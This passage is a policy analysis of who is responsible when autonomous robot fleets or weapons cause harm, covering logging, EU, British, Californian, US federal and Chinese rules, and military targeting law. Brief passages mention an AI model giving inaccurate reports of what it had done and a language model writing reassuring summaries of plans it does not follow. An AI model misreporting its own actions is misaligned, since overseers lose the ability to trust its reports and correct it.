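Elish's cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open but appeared closed in the control room, because the indicator showed the command to close and not the valve's position. The operators misunderstood what was happening, cut back the emergency cooling, and took much of the blame. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They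 stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Public discussion centred on the pilots' errors, but flying a highly automated aircraft had given them little practice at this kind of flying.

The person nearest the machine may also be at fault. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors in Arizona charged the safety driver but not the company. US accident investigators concluded that the driver had been looking at a phone, and criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Elish's idea doesn't excuse a driver like this, but it is a reason to continue the inquiry beyond her.

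Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing the philosopher John Danaher, note that a culpability gap can strengthen the desire for a scapegoat. The supervisor of the delivery robots is an obvious candidate. Like the warehouse supervisor who approves every plan within two seconds, this one could refuse the route but had almost no information to judge it by. The ten-second veto did little to protect pedestrians, but it let the company blame the supervisor. Longo cites research suggesting that requiring human approval can also shift responsibility from designers to frontline staff.

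To judge the supervisor's share of responsibility fairly, investigators could show the same screen to twenty other trained supervisors, mixed in with an ordinary hour's work, and count how many veto the route. If only one does, the supervisor performed normally and the fault lies in the job. If nineteen do, the supervisor was probably careless.

### Does a single network make responsibility clearer?

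There is a good case that central command helps with accountability. If sixty couriers worked independently, an investigator would have to rely on their memories. A command network can record every order in one place, timed to the second, and the woman knows which company to write to. After the accident, a single change to the map can keep all sixty robots away from street markets. In a distributed swarm, investigators would have to gather records from many robots and work out how each one's movements had affected its neighbours.

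But a single log can show that the planner chose the shopping street without showing why. Matthias observes that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so people can find out only by testing how it behaves. A planner built on a language model could generate a reason for each route, but the stated reason might be wrong. Reports by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra of what it had done, for example, were not always accurate.

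Having one owner also has a drawback, because the company that keeps the log has the most to lose from disclosing it. California's complaints against Cruise included the company's failure to disclose that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian. Other companies will hold some of the evidence. The developer has the training data and the robot's maker has its test results, and both may claim them as trade secrets.

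Investigators can test what caused the decision even though the model is opaque. They can restore the planner as it was that afternoon, run the decision again and change one thing at a time. Suppose it picks the shopping street in 940 of 1,000 runs. If it does so in only 30 runs after investigators add the crowd to its map, the missing information was the main cause, and the firm that drew up the map and the company that approved it may be responsible. If it still picks the street in 910 runs, the missing information mattered little, and the fault lies in the model or in the goal the company gave it.

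Such a test also shows whether the planner responded to the reason that mattered, as the tracking condition for meaningful human control requires. If the planner cannot receive information about crowds, investigators cannot run the test, but they have found an important limit in its design.

On balance, a single network makes it easier to establish what happened but harder to explain why. It helps the injured woman only if someone outside the company can obtain the log and test the planner.

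### What the log must record

A useful log would have to answer five questions about the accident.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Why did the planner choose this street? | The version of the model, including anything it had learned since installation; its goal and settings; the information it received; the routes it rejected and their scores |
| Did the robot receive the order correctly? | When the network sent the order, when the robot received it and when it acted on it |
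| Could the robot have avoided her? | Its speed, camera and sensor data, the objects its software detected, and its steering and braking |
| Could the supervisor have stopped it? | What was on the screen and for how long, the other alerts at the time, and whether the veto button worked |
| Who knew about the danger? | Test results, warnings between the firms, complaints, near misses, and the names of those who approved the map, the goal and the staffing |

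The records in the last row are the easiest to leave out, because they date from months before the accident and belong to different firms. Without them, an investigator would have an exact record of the veto the supervisor did not use but no record of the meeting at which someone decided to leave crowds off the map, and would be more likely to blame the supervisor.

The clocks on the robot and the supervisor's computer also have to agree. If they differ by two seconds, nobody can tell whether a stop command came before or after the collision. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers three metres in that time.

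Longo adds that the records should be tamper-proof, and mentions proposals for an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder. One common technique gives each entry $e_i$ a digital fingerprint $h_i$, which a program calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

If someone changes an entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside body. This protects entries only after the system has made them, so it cannot reveal that the company never recorded the complaints.

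Detailed logs create privacy problems. The robots' cameras film everyone they pass, and recordings of the supervisor's screen show how the supervisor works. Longo warns that employers may reuse data collected for safety to rank or discipline staff. A company could reduce both problems by deleting the detailed recordings after a few days unless somebody reports an injury or a near miss. Longo also wants investigators to use logs to distinguish between reasonable mistakes, lack of skill and deliberate violations, since each needs a different response.

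Even a perfect log may only show that the wrong person had control. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". In the delivery case, the log can close an epistemic gap by showing who did what. But if it shows that only the supervisor could have stopped robot 12, and that the supervisor had no way to see the crowd, control was misaligned and the company has to redesign the job.

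What the parties owe the woman depends on what the log contains. If a stallholder had complained about the robots two weeks earlier and the fleet company had filed the complaint unread, the company would be to blame, and the supervisor hardly at all. If the maker had known that its robots swerved badly in crowds and had kept this from its customers, much of the blame would shift to the maker. If all five parties had taken sensible precautions and the market had appeared that morning without a permit, perhaps nobody would be to blame. The fleet company would still owe her an explanation and an apology, because it chose to run robots among pedestrians. Whether it would also have to pay her, even if it was not at fault, depends on the law of liability.

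## What does the law require of civilian robot fleets?

Who pays for the woman's broken hip depends on where the accident happened and whether the law treats the delivery robot as a machine or a vehicle. Lawmakers have written special rules for driverless cars, but for warehouse carts and delivery robots they have mostly adapted older law on product safety, workplaces and accidents. The rules differ on whether a person must be able to intervene, which company answers to the authorities, and who compensates the injured.

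### A supervisor for machines in the European Union

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive that assumed a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. The new regulation covers warehouse carts, many farm robots and probably delivery robots on pavements, but excludes cars, aircraft and machines built specially for military or police use.

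The new regulation introduces a supervisor, a person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. "Where relevant", the manufacturer must build in a supervisory function. If a cart gets stuck beside a ramp, for example, this function must alert the supervisor and give them a complete and accurate view of what the cart is doing. The supervisor can then stop the cart, restart it or move it to a safe position. The function may not allow any other commands, so nobody can use it to drive the cart around the floor. The cart must be unable to operate when the function is not active.

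CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, describes this as "the possibility to have a supervisor" in *The new Machinery Regulation is published*. The words "where relevant" leave manufacturers some room to argue that a particular machine does not need one.

The supervisor may use these controls only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are working. This rule makes sense for a restart, which could crush someone out of view. Read literally, the rule also forbids a remote stop when the camera fails. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by making the cart stop by itself whenever the picture is lost. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders. It must also work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect nearby people and obstacles, and sometimes both.

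The regulation does not limit the number of machines per supervisor. It defines supervision as "non permanent", so nobody has to watch every cart all the time. A supervisor who looked at each of two hundred carts for three seconds would need ten minutes to check them all. The display could meet the legal standard for each cart even if the supervisor missed most of what happened.

A fleet might count as one machine, because the definition of machinery includes groups of machines "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". If carts under one command network fit this description, whoever joins them together must assess the risks of the fleet as well as those of each cart. This could reveal orders that are safe individually but together would make the carts block a fire exit. However, the wording suits a production line better than carts that can each work alone, so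 it is uncertain how a court would apply it.

The manufacturer answers to the authorities for the machine's design. National authorities can order the correction, withdrawal or recall of a machine that presents a risk, even if it meets every requirement. A company that substantially modifies a machine, including through software, takes over the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer had not planned it and it creates or increases a danger that requires new protective measures. How a company staffs its fleet falls mainly under national workplace law, which must follow EU directives on safe equipment and training.

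### Article 14 and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to meaningful human control. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

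Robot makers had expected to have to comply with both laws. On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly. Cars were already on that list. The European Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14 and several other articles of the AI Act, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

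The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery should therefore get its new requirements no later than other products do. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French body that studies workplace risks, describes the aim as reorganising obligations, not eliminating them. It adds that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

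The move could eliminate the fleet company's own duty. The new requirements must reflect articles about how a manufacturer designs, documents and monitors its system, and Article 26, which sets out the fleet company's duty, is not one of them. A cart could therefore have an excellent override while no AI rule requires the warehouse to put a trained person in charge of it.

A planner may not count as high-risk. For machinery, that depends on whether the AI is a safety component or itself a machine, and on whether an outside body has to assess it. The omnibus defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure endangers people or property. According to its preamble, software meant only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient has no safety function. The planner that sent a delivery robot through a street market was meant to save four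 minutes, so its developer could argue that it had no safety function. The developer could also argue that it did not fail, since it did what the company had asked. The high-risk rules might then cover the robot's pedestrian-detection software but not the planner.

The AI Act treats software as high-risk if it allocates tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal traits. From December 2027, Article 14 could therefore apply when a command network assigns work to its staff, even if it does not apply when the network assigns work to robots.

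### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if they were not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Robots that the delivery company bought in 2025 remain under the 1985 directive, so two identical robots could fall under different laws.

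The directive treats software as a product, so the planner's developer could be liable alongside the robot's maker, even if nobody is to blame for what the planner learned. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts have to consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale and its effect on connected products. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software they still control, for example through updates.

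The woman still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, and the companies have most of the evidence. If she can make her claim plausible, a court can order them to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If a company doesn't comply, the court must presume that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help her considerably if the company that sold the planner owns its log.

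If several companies are liable for the same injury, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. For compensation, this solves much of the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many parties contributed to a harm. But manufacturers can still avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, except in countries that have removed this defence.

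This directive may not make the fleet company liable, because it covers manufacturers, and sometimes importers and sellers, but not a business that only uses the product. If the robots and the planner were as safe as anyone could expect, and the mistake was giving one supervisor sixty robots, the woman would have to sue under national law, which often means proving carelessness. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

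### Two responsible companies in Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out most clearly who is responsible for a driverless car. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. The Act therefore does not rely on a person on the loop for each movement. It requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

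Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the company that developed the driving system, which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test. If the vehicle carries no one who could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and is generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems. One company can hold both roles. In the San Francisco blackout, the licensed operator would have been responsible for the slow responses to requests from cars at dark signals, and the self-driving entity for the decision to have the cars send those requests. If two firms held the roles, each might blame the other, but the regulator would know which firms to question.

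The government can fine these companies, order them to make changes and suspend their authorisation. A company also commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it has to provide. Under such a rule, a company could be prosecuted if, like Cruise, it failed to tell regulators that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian.

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the vehicle's insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. This is simpler for a victim than the EU's product liability rules, because any technical dispute about the software takes place after the victim has been paid.

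Much of the 2024 Act depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the Department for Transport announced that it would allow small pilots of taxi and bus services without safety drivers from spring 2026, and planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The Act covers road vehicles, so it would not apply if a cart hit someone in a warehouse.

### California's rules for driverless vehicles

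California has regulated driverless vehicles since 2018. Its original rules required a communication link between each vehicle and a remote operator, who could follow the vehicle's location and status and talk to passengers. The state adopted a comprehensive update on 28 April 2026, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A hearing paper from the California State Assembly calls it the most significant change since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment. The update also covers remote operation. While drafting it, the DMV said it wanted remote drivers to "meet high standards for safety, accountability and responsiveness", according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail.

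Some of the new duties address problems that the San Francisco blackout exposed. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to maintain a dedicated emergency response service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that they must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and that local officials can use electronic boundaries (geofencing) to keep vehicles out of an area during an emergency. The state law behind this power, AB 1777, gives a company two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The cars need longer than that to leave, and any that have lost their link will not receive the order.

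The same changes closed a gap in traffic law that had left police officers with no driver to ticket. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Companies must also report collisions, certain system failures and immobilised vehicles, with the details depending on their permit. The DMV can demand information about risky behaviour.

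A notice to a company can reveal much more than a ticket to a human driver, because every car with the same software may make the same mistake. If a fault caused each of a thousand cars to make one illegal turn a day, the fleet would make three thousand illegal turns before the first reply was due. Koopman told ABC7 News that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that counting violations may be enough to make it improve. That seems plausible if the DMV is willing to restrict or suspend a permit when the count is high, as it did with Cruise.

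In California, companies must show that they can pay up to $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. An injured person still has to claim under ordinary accident or product liability law, because the state has no equivalent of the British rule that makes the insurer pay first.

### The federal investigation of Waymo's school-bus passes

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle safety, while states license drivers and write most traffic law. The investigation of Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses shows why a driverless taxi with remote staff does not fit this division well.

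The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) estimated that the investigation concerned 2,000 vehicles. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said the defect could cause cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus to set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo owned all the cars and had already installed the new software, so they did not have to visit a workshop.

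Most of the reported violations happened after that update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has therefore opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) dates the query's opening to 6 November 2026, three days before the announcement. The Austin school district in Texas had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

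Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because school buses run much less in summer and a car can break the law without being cited.

In one of the cases after the update, the car drove on because a remote assistant had given it the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, places the assistant in Michigan and the car in Texas. A recall can change the question the car sends or stop it from relying on the answer. It is poorly suited to fixing problems with an assistant's training, workload or screen, because recalls exist for defects in vehicles. The NTSB can recommend changes to any of these but cannot order them.

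A state can regulate remote staff, wherever they work, by making their qualifications a condition of the company's permit. But each state would then set its own conditions for people who may assist cars in several states during one shift, which is a good argument for a federal rule. Missy Cummings, whose drone experiment measured how long robots wait for a person, called for one after the blackout. She told Reuters that the government should ensure that companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure.

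### China's draft standard

After failures of remote assistance, China wants cars to depend less on it. According to 凤凰网, the drafters of a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems completed the version for government approval on 16 June 2026, eleven weeks after the Wuhan stoppage. Under the standard, if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the vehicle's onboard system would have to carry out a reasonable control strategy without relying on remote staff.

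The effect depends on what counts as "reasonable". A company could argue that it is reasonable to stop at once, as the cars in Wuhan did. A useful standard would specify where a car may stop and how long it may take to get there, much as Smith proposes for the minimal-risk condition.

The draft's rule suits different places from the EU's rule that a machine must not operate when its supervisory function is inactive, though the two appear to conflict. Stopping on the spot is usually safe in a warehouse but often dangerous on a fast road. Pavement robots are harder to classify because they use both quiet paths, where stopping is harmless, and pedestrian crossings, where it can cause harm.

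China also has one of the few explicit staffing ratios. Trial guidelines issued by its Ministry of Transport in December 2023 allow operators of fully driverless taxis to use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agrees, but require at least one officer for every three taxis. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations make the owner or manager of a driverless vehicle pay compensation when the vehicle is at fault, and allow them to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident.

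### What the laws leave open

| Jurisdiction | Must a person be able to intervene? | Who answers to the authorities? | Who pays for an injury? | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, machinery | Yes, where relevant: stop, restart or move the machine to safety | The manufacturer for design; the employer for workplace use | Manufacturers of defective robots or software; others under national law | Machinery rules from 20 January 2027; liability rules for products sold after 9 December 2026; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
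| Britain, road vehicles | Nobody has to monitor each movement, but a licensed operator must respond to problems | The self-driving entity and the operator | The insurer first, which can recover the money | Full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| California, road vehicles | A remote operator must have a link to the car, and emergency crews must get an answer within 30 seconds | The manufacturer that holds the permit | Whoever is liable under state law; the company must be able to cover $5 million | Emergency duties and violation notices since 1 July 2026 |
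| US federal, road vehicles | No general rule on remote staff | The manufacturer, for safety defects | Left mainly to state law | School-bus recall query opened in November 2026 |
| China, road vehicles | Taxis may use remote officers, but under the draft the car must cope without help | The transport company for its service | In Shenzhen, the owner or manager, who can recover the money | Draft standard completed in June 2026; staffing guidelines since 2023 |

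Few laws set staffing ratios. The Machinery Regulation and the British Act set none. China requires one officer for every three taxis, which is stricter than current American practice. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty, compared with Waymo's 70. That is several times as many as the hypothetical fleet needed during its blackout, and almost all of them would be idle on an ordinary evening. American law is stricter still for small commercial drones. A pilot may fly only one at a time unless the aviation regulator grants a waiver.

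A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it doesn't account for how often the robots need help. Cummings and Koopman suggest additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, to ensure that the company can handle large-scale failures. This seems better than a ratio if the company has to prove in a test that it can handle them. A regulator could simulate a power cut across a third of a city, send the resulting requests to the company's real staff, and measure where the cars wait and for how long. The company could pass by hiring people, improving its software or running fewer cars. California's 30-second limit is similar, but it covers calls from emergency crews, not requests from the cars.

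Vehicle law is also more developed than the law for other robots, with the important exception of rules on supervision. The Machinery Regulation specifies for makers of autonomous carts what a supervisor must be able to see and do, in more detail than many road rules do for remote assistants. On responsibility and compensation, the law for other robots is far behind. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has no specific standard for robots and relies mainly on employers' general duty to prevent serious hazards and on voluntary industry standards. Florida requires a company to insure its pavement delivery robots for at least $100,000 in total, a fiftieth of what California requires for driverless cars. A lower figure is reasonable because delivery robots are lighter and slower, but a claim for one broken hip could use up the $100,000 that covers a whole fleet.

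## What do military rules require of those who command autonomous weapons?

Most of these civilian laws do not apply to armed forces. The AI Act, for example, excludes AI that serves only military purposes. A commander of armed drones must instead follow the law of armed conflict, which binds every side in a war, and their own government's policies. Neither that law nor American policy requires a person to approve each shot.

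### Recommending a target and tasking a weapon

Some military AI analyses images and intercepted signals and recommends targets to people, who decide whether to attack. A command network for weapons goes further by directing where each drone flies and perhaps selecting its targets.

AI systems already help recommend targets in large military operations. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an article by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security Newswire, reports US Central Command's claim that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran in early 2026. AI-assisted systems helped them. That is about one target every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long officers spent on each target, because many can work at once and they may have chosen some targets weeks earlier. If they had only seconds for each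 recommendation, their approval would add as little as that of the warehouse supervisor with two seconds per plan.

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack no matter what kind of software helped with it. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, covers only weapon systems, so it excludes unarmed vehicles and, in general, software that only gives advice.

| What the software does | Who selects the target | Position under the 2023 directive |
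|---|---|---|
| Recommends a target to an officer, who orders the attack | The officer | Generally outside the directive |
| Sends a drone to attack a target that a person has selected | A person | Semi-autonomous weapon; testing rules apply, usually without senior review |
| Finds and attacks targets while a person can stop it | The software | Autonomous weapon; senior review, with some exemptions |
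| Finds and attacks targets without a link to anyone | The software | Autonomous weapon; senior review |

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that a kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) should count as a weapon system in its own right when software runs it. There is a good case for this, because a program that picks one building out of ten thousand has more influence on who dies than the guidance system of the missile that hits it, even if an officer presses the button. But reviewing every program that handles intelligence would take reviewers away from the dangerous ones. A narrower rule could cover any program whose recommendations officers cannot check in the time they have.

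In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets but did not publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter describes a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would take people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements could be accurate, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

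### Directive 3000.09

The current publicly known rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes weapons that a person watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by a pilot, attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected.

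War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. Somebody has to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but can do so before launch and does not have to steer it by hand. This is closer to command through orders given beforehand than to constant supervision.

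A flexible standard can allow for differences between weapons. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea has seconds to react and few civilians nearby, while a drone over a town has more time and more civilians around it. But without a minimum, it is difficult for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a level of judgement was too low. Allies also word their standards differently. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, lists "appropriate human oversight" in British rules and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles. It also cites a joint statement of September 2025 in which 42 states called for "meaningful human control". A British and an American officer in one headquarters could therefore task the same fleet under different standards.

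The directive's technical requirements are more exact. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, includes a rule that a weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Developers have to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and trained operators must be able to understand its display. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers have to examine it again. A planner that kept learning in the field, like the one in the grocery-delivery example, would need repeated testing.

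Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, are among the three both times. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but Congress must then be notified. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon still discloses little about which weapons go through review.

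Semi-autonomous weapons do not usually go through that review, so developers have a reason to prefer the label. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons that can act fully autonomously are used as semi-autonomous ones only because of policy. A person selects their targets because an order requires it. A different order could end that practice immediately, so reviewers should judge such weapons by what they can do.

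The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so some of the 2023 rules may have changed. An update is reasonable, since the 2023 edition predates most work on language models that plan for groups of robots. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried about the haste and asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

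The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system or prevent its use. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that earlier in the year the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier's off switch could stop a faulty fleet, but it could also leave soldiers without support during a battle. Without such a switch, more depends on officers, and Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability in the chain of command, not with outside regulators.

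### A plain-language order to a mixed fleet

Software such as the planned Orchestrator, which would turn everyday English into commands for many vehicles, makes "appropriate" judgement harder to define. Suppose an officer tells a fleet of camera drones, armed drones and boats, "Stop anyone landing on the north beach before dawn." The officer has decided the place, the deadline and the purpose, but the software still has to work out whether "stop" means warn, block or sink, and whether "anyone" includes a family in a fishing boat. If the software fires, the officer will have decided to defend the beach without judging whether to attack those particular people.

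The fleet could also be an autonomous weapon even if none of its vehicles is one alone. For example, an unarmed camera drone detects a boat, the planner ranks it as a threat, and an armed drone attacks the position it receives. Together they have selected and attacked a target without a person, which fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. Reviewers would miss this if they examined only the armed drone, so they would have to treat the vehicles and their shared planner as one weapon system.

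One safeguard is to have the software restate the order in fixed terms before any armed vehicle moves. The restatement would list the permitted types of target, the area, the end time, the maximum number of attacks, and what each vehicle does if its link fails. The officer could then remove fishing boats, for example, from the permitted targets. A separate program, like Liu and colleagues' checker, would have to enforce the version the officer approved, because a language model can write a reassuring summary of a plan it does not follow.

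Operators who give orders in plain language still need training. The Pentagon wants people without special training to be able to use the Orchestrator, but the directive requires operators to understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. An officer who no longer has to learn menus must still know, for example, how often the camera misidentifies a fishing rod as a rifle. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners for the new command had until 4 December 2026 to direct the armed services on career fields for robotics. Robotics specialists could give the orders themselves or check orders given by others.

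A commander cannot judge software the way they judge a soldier. An officer who has seen a sergeant plan a river crossing can assume that he reads maps well, but an AI agent that completes a long task may fail at a short one. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), which argues that armed forces should treat AI agents as subordinates, cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. Nichols proposes qualifying agents for each task separately, which seems right, though nobody can test every situation that a loosely worded order might create.

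### What the law asks before and during an attack

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and they must not attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they expect. They must cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Nobody may attack a person who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

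These duties belong to people. A commander may use a machine to help carry them out, but has to know enough about the machine and the place to expect a lawful result. Time makes this difficult. If a drone flies at speed $v$ and may search freely for a time $t$, the area it can reach is roughly

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

A weapon flying at 20 metres a second can reach an area of about 18 square kilometres in two minutes and about 450 in ten, so five times the flight time gives 25 times the area. A commander may know that 18 square kilometres of desert contain only tanks, but could hardly know that about 450 square kilometres of farmland.

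Weighing civilian harm against military advantage also depends on facts that change. A planner can estimate how many people are near a bridge, but the value of destroying it depends on the campaign. If friendly troops captured the bridge an hour ago, destroying it may have no value, and a drone without a link won't receive that news. When an enemy jams the link, the commander can no longer cancel the attack and might claim to be excused from the duty to do so. But the law also requires feasible precautions when the attack is planned, and a commander who expected the jamming could have set a shorter flight or a smaller area.

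Article 36 of Protocol I also obliges states to check whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal. The campaign group behind "meaningful human control" takes its name from this article. For software, the legal check is reliable only to the extent that the deployed version matches the one lawyers reviewed.

### Command responsibility and where machines fit badly

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed. International courts require that the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know that they were committing crimes or were about to, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have the offenders punished. The statute of the International Criminal Court is somewhat stricter for military commanders, because it also covers crimes they "should have known"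 about.

The doctrine of command responsibility assumes that subordinates are human. It requires someone below the commander to have committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent. A drone has no legal intent, so if it bombs an ambulance by mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, and there is no offender to punish.

Commanders may also not know that a weapon is likely to go wrong. Officers learn to notice drunkenness, hatred or earlier abuses in a unit, but the warning signs in software are failed tests, near misses and error reports from other units, which may be in a contractor's files. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that interactions between the parts of an AI battle-management system can produce behaviour that nobody programmed and lead weapons to the wrong targets. A commander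 could hardly have had reason to know of a fault that appears only when those parts interact.

Command responsibility can still apply to the people above those who launch the weapons. If a drone crew knowingly launches an unlawful attack, the general above them can be responsible for failing to stop or punish them, because the crew are human subordinates. The officer who orders the launch can also be directly guilty of the attack. Suppose a fleet hits an ambulance, and the commander reads the report but sends the same fleet out again unchanged. If it hits another ambulance, the commander cannot claim to have been unaware of the risk. Whether that makes the commander a war criminal is less certain, because the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and taking a known risk may fall short of that.

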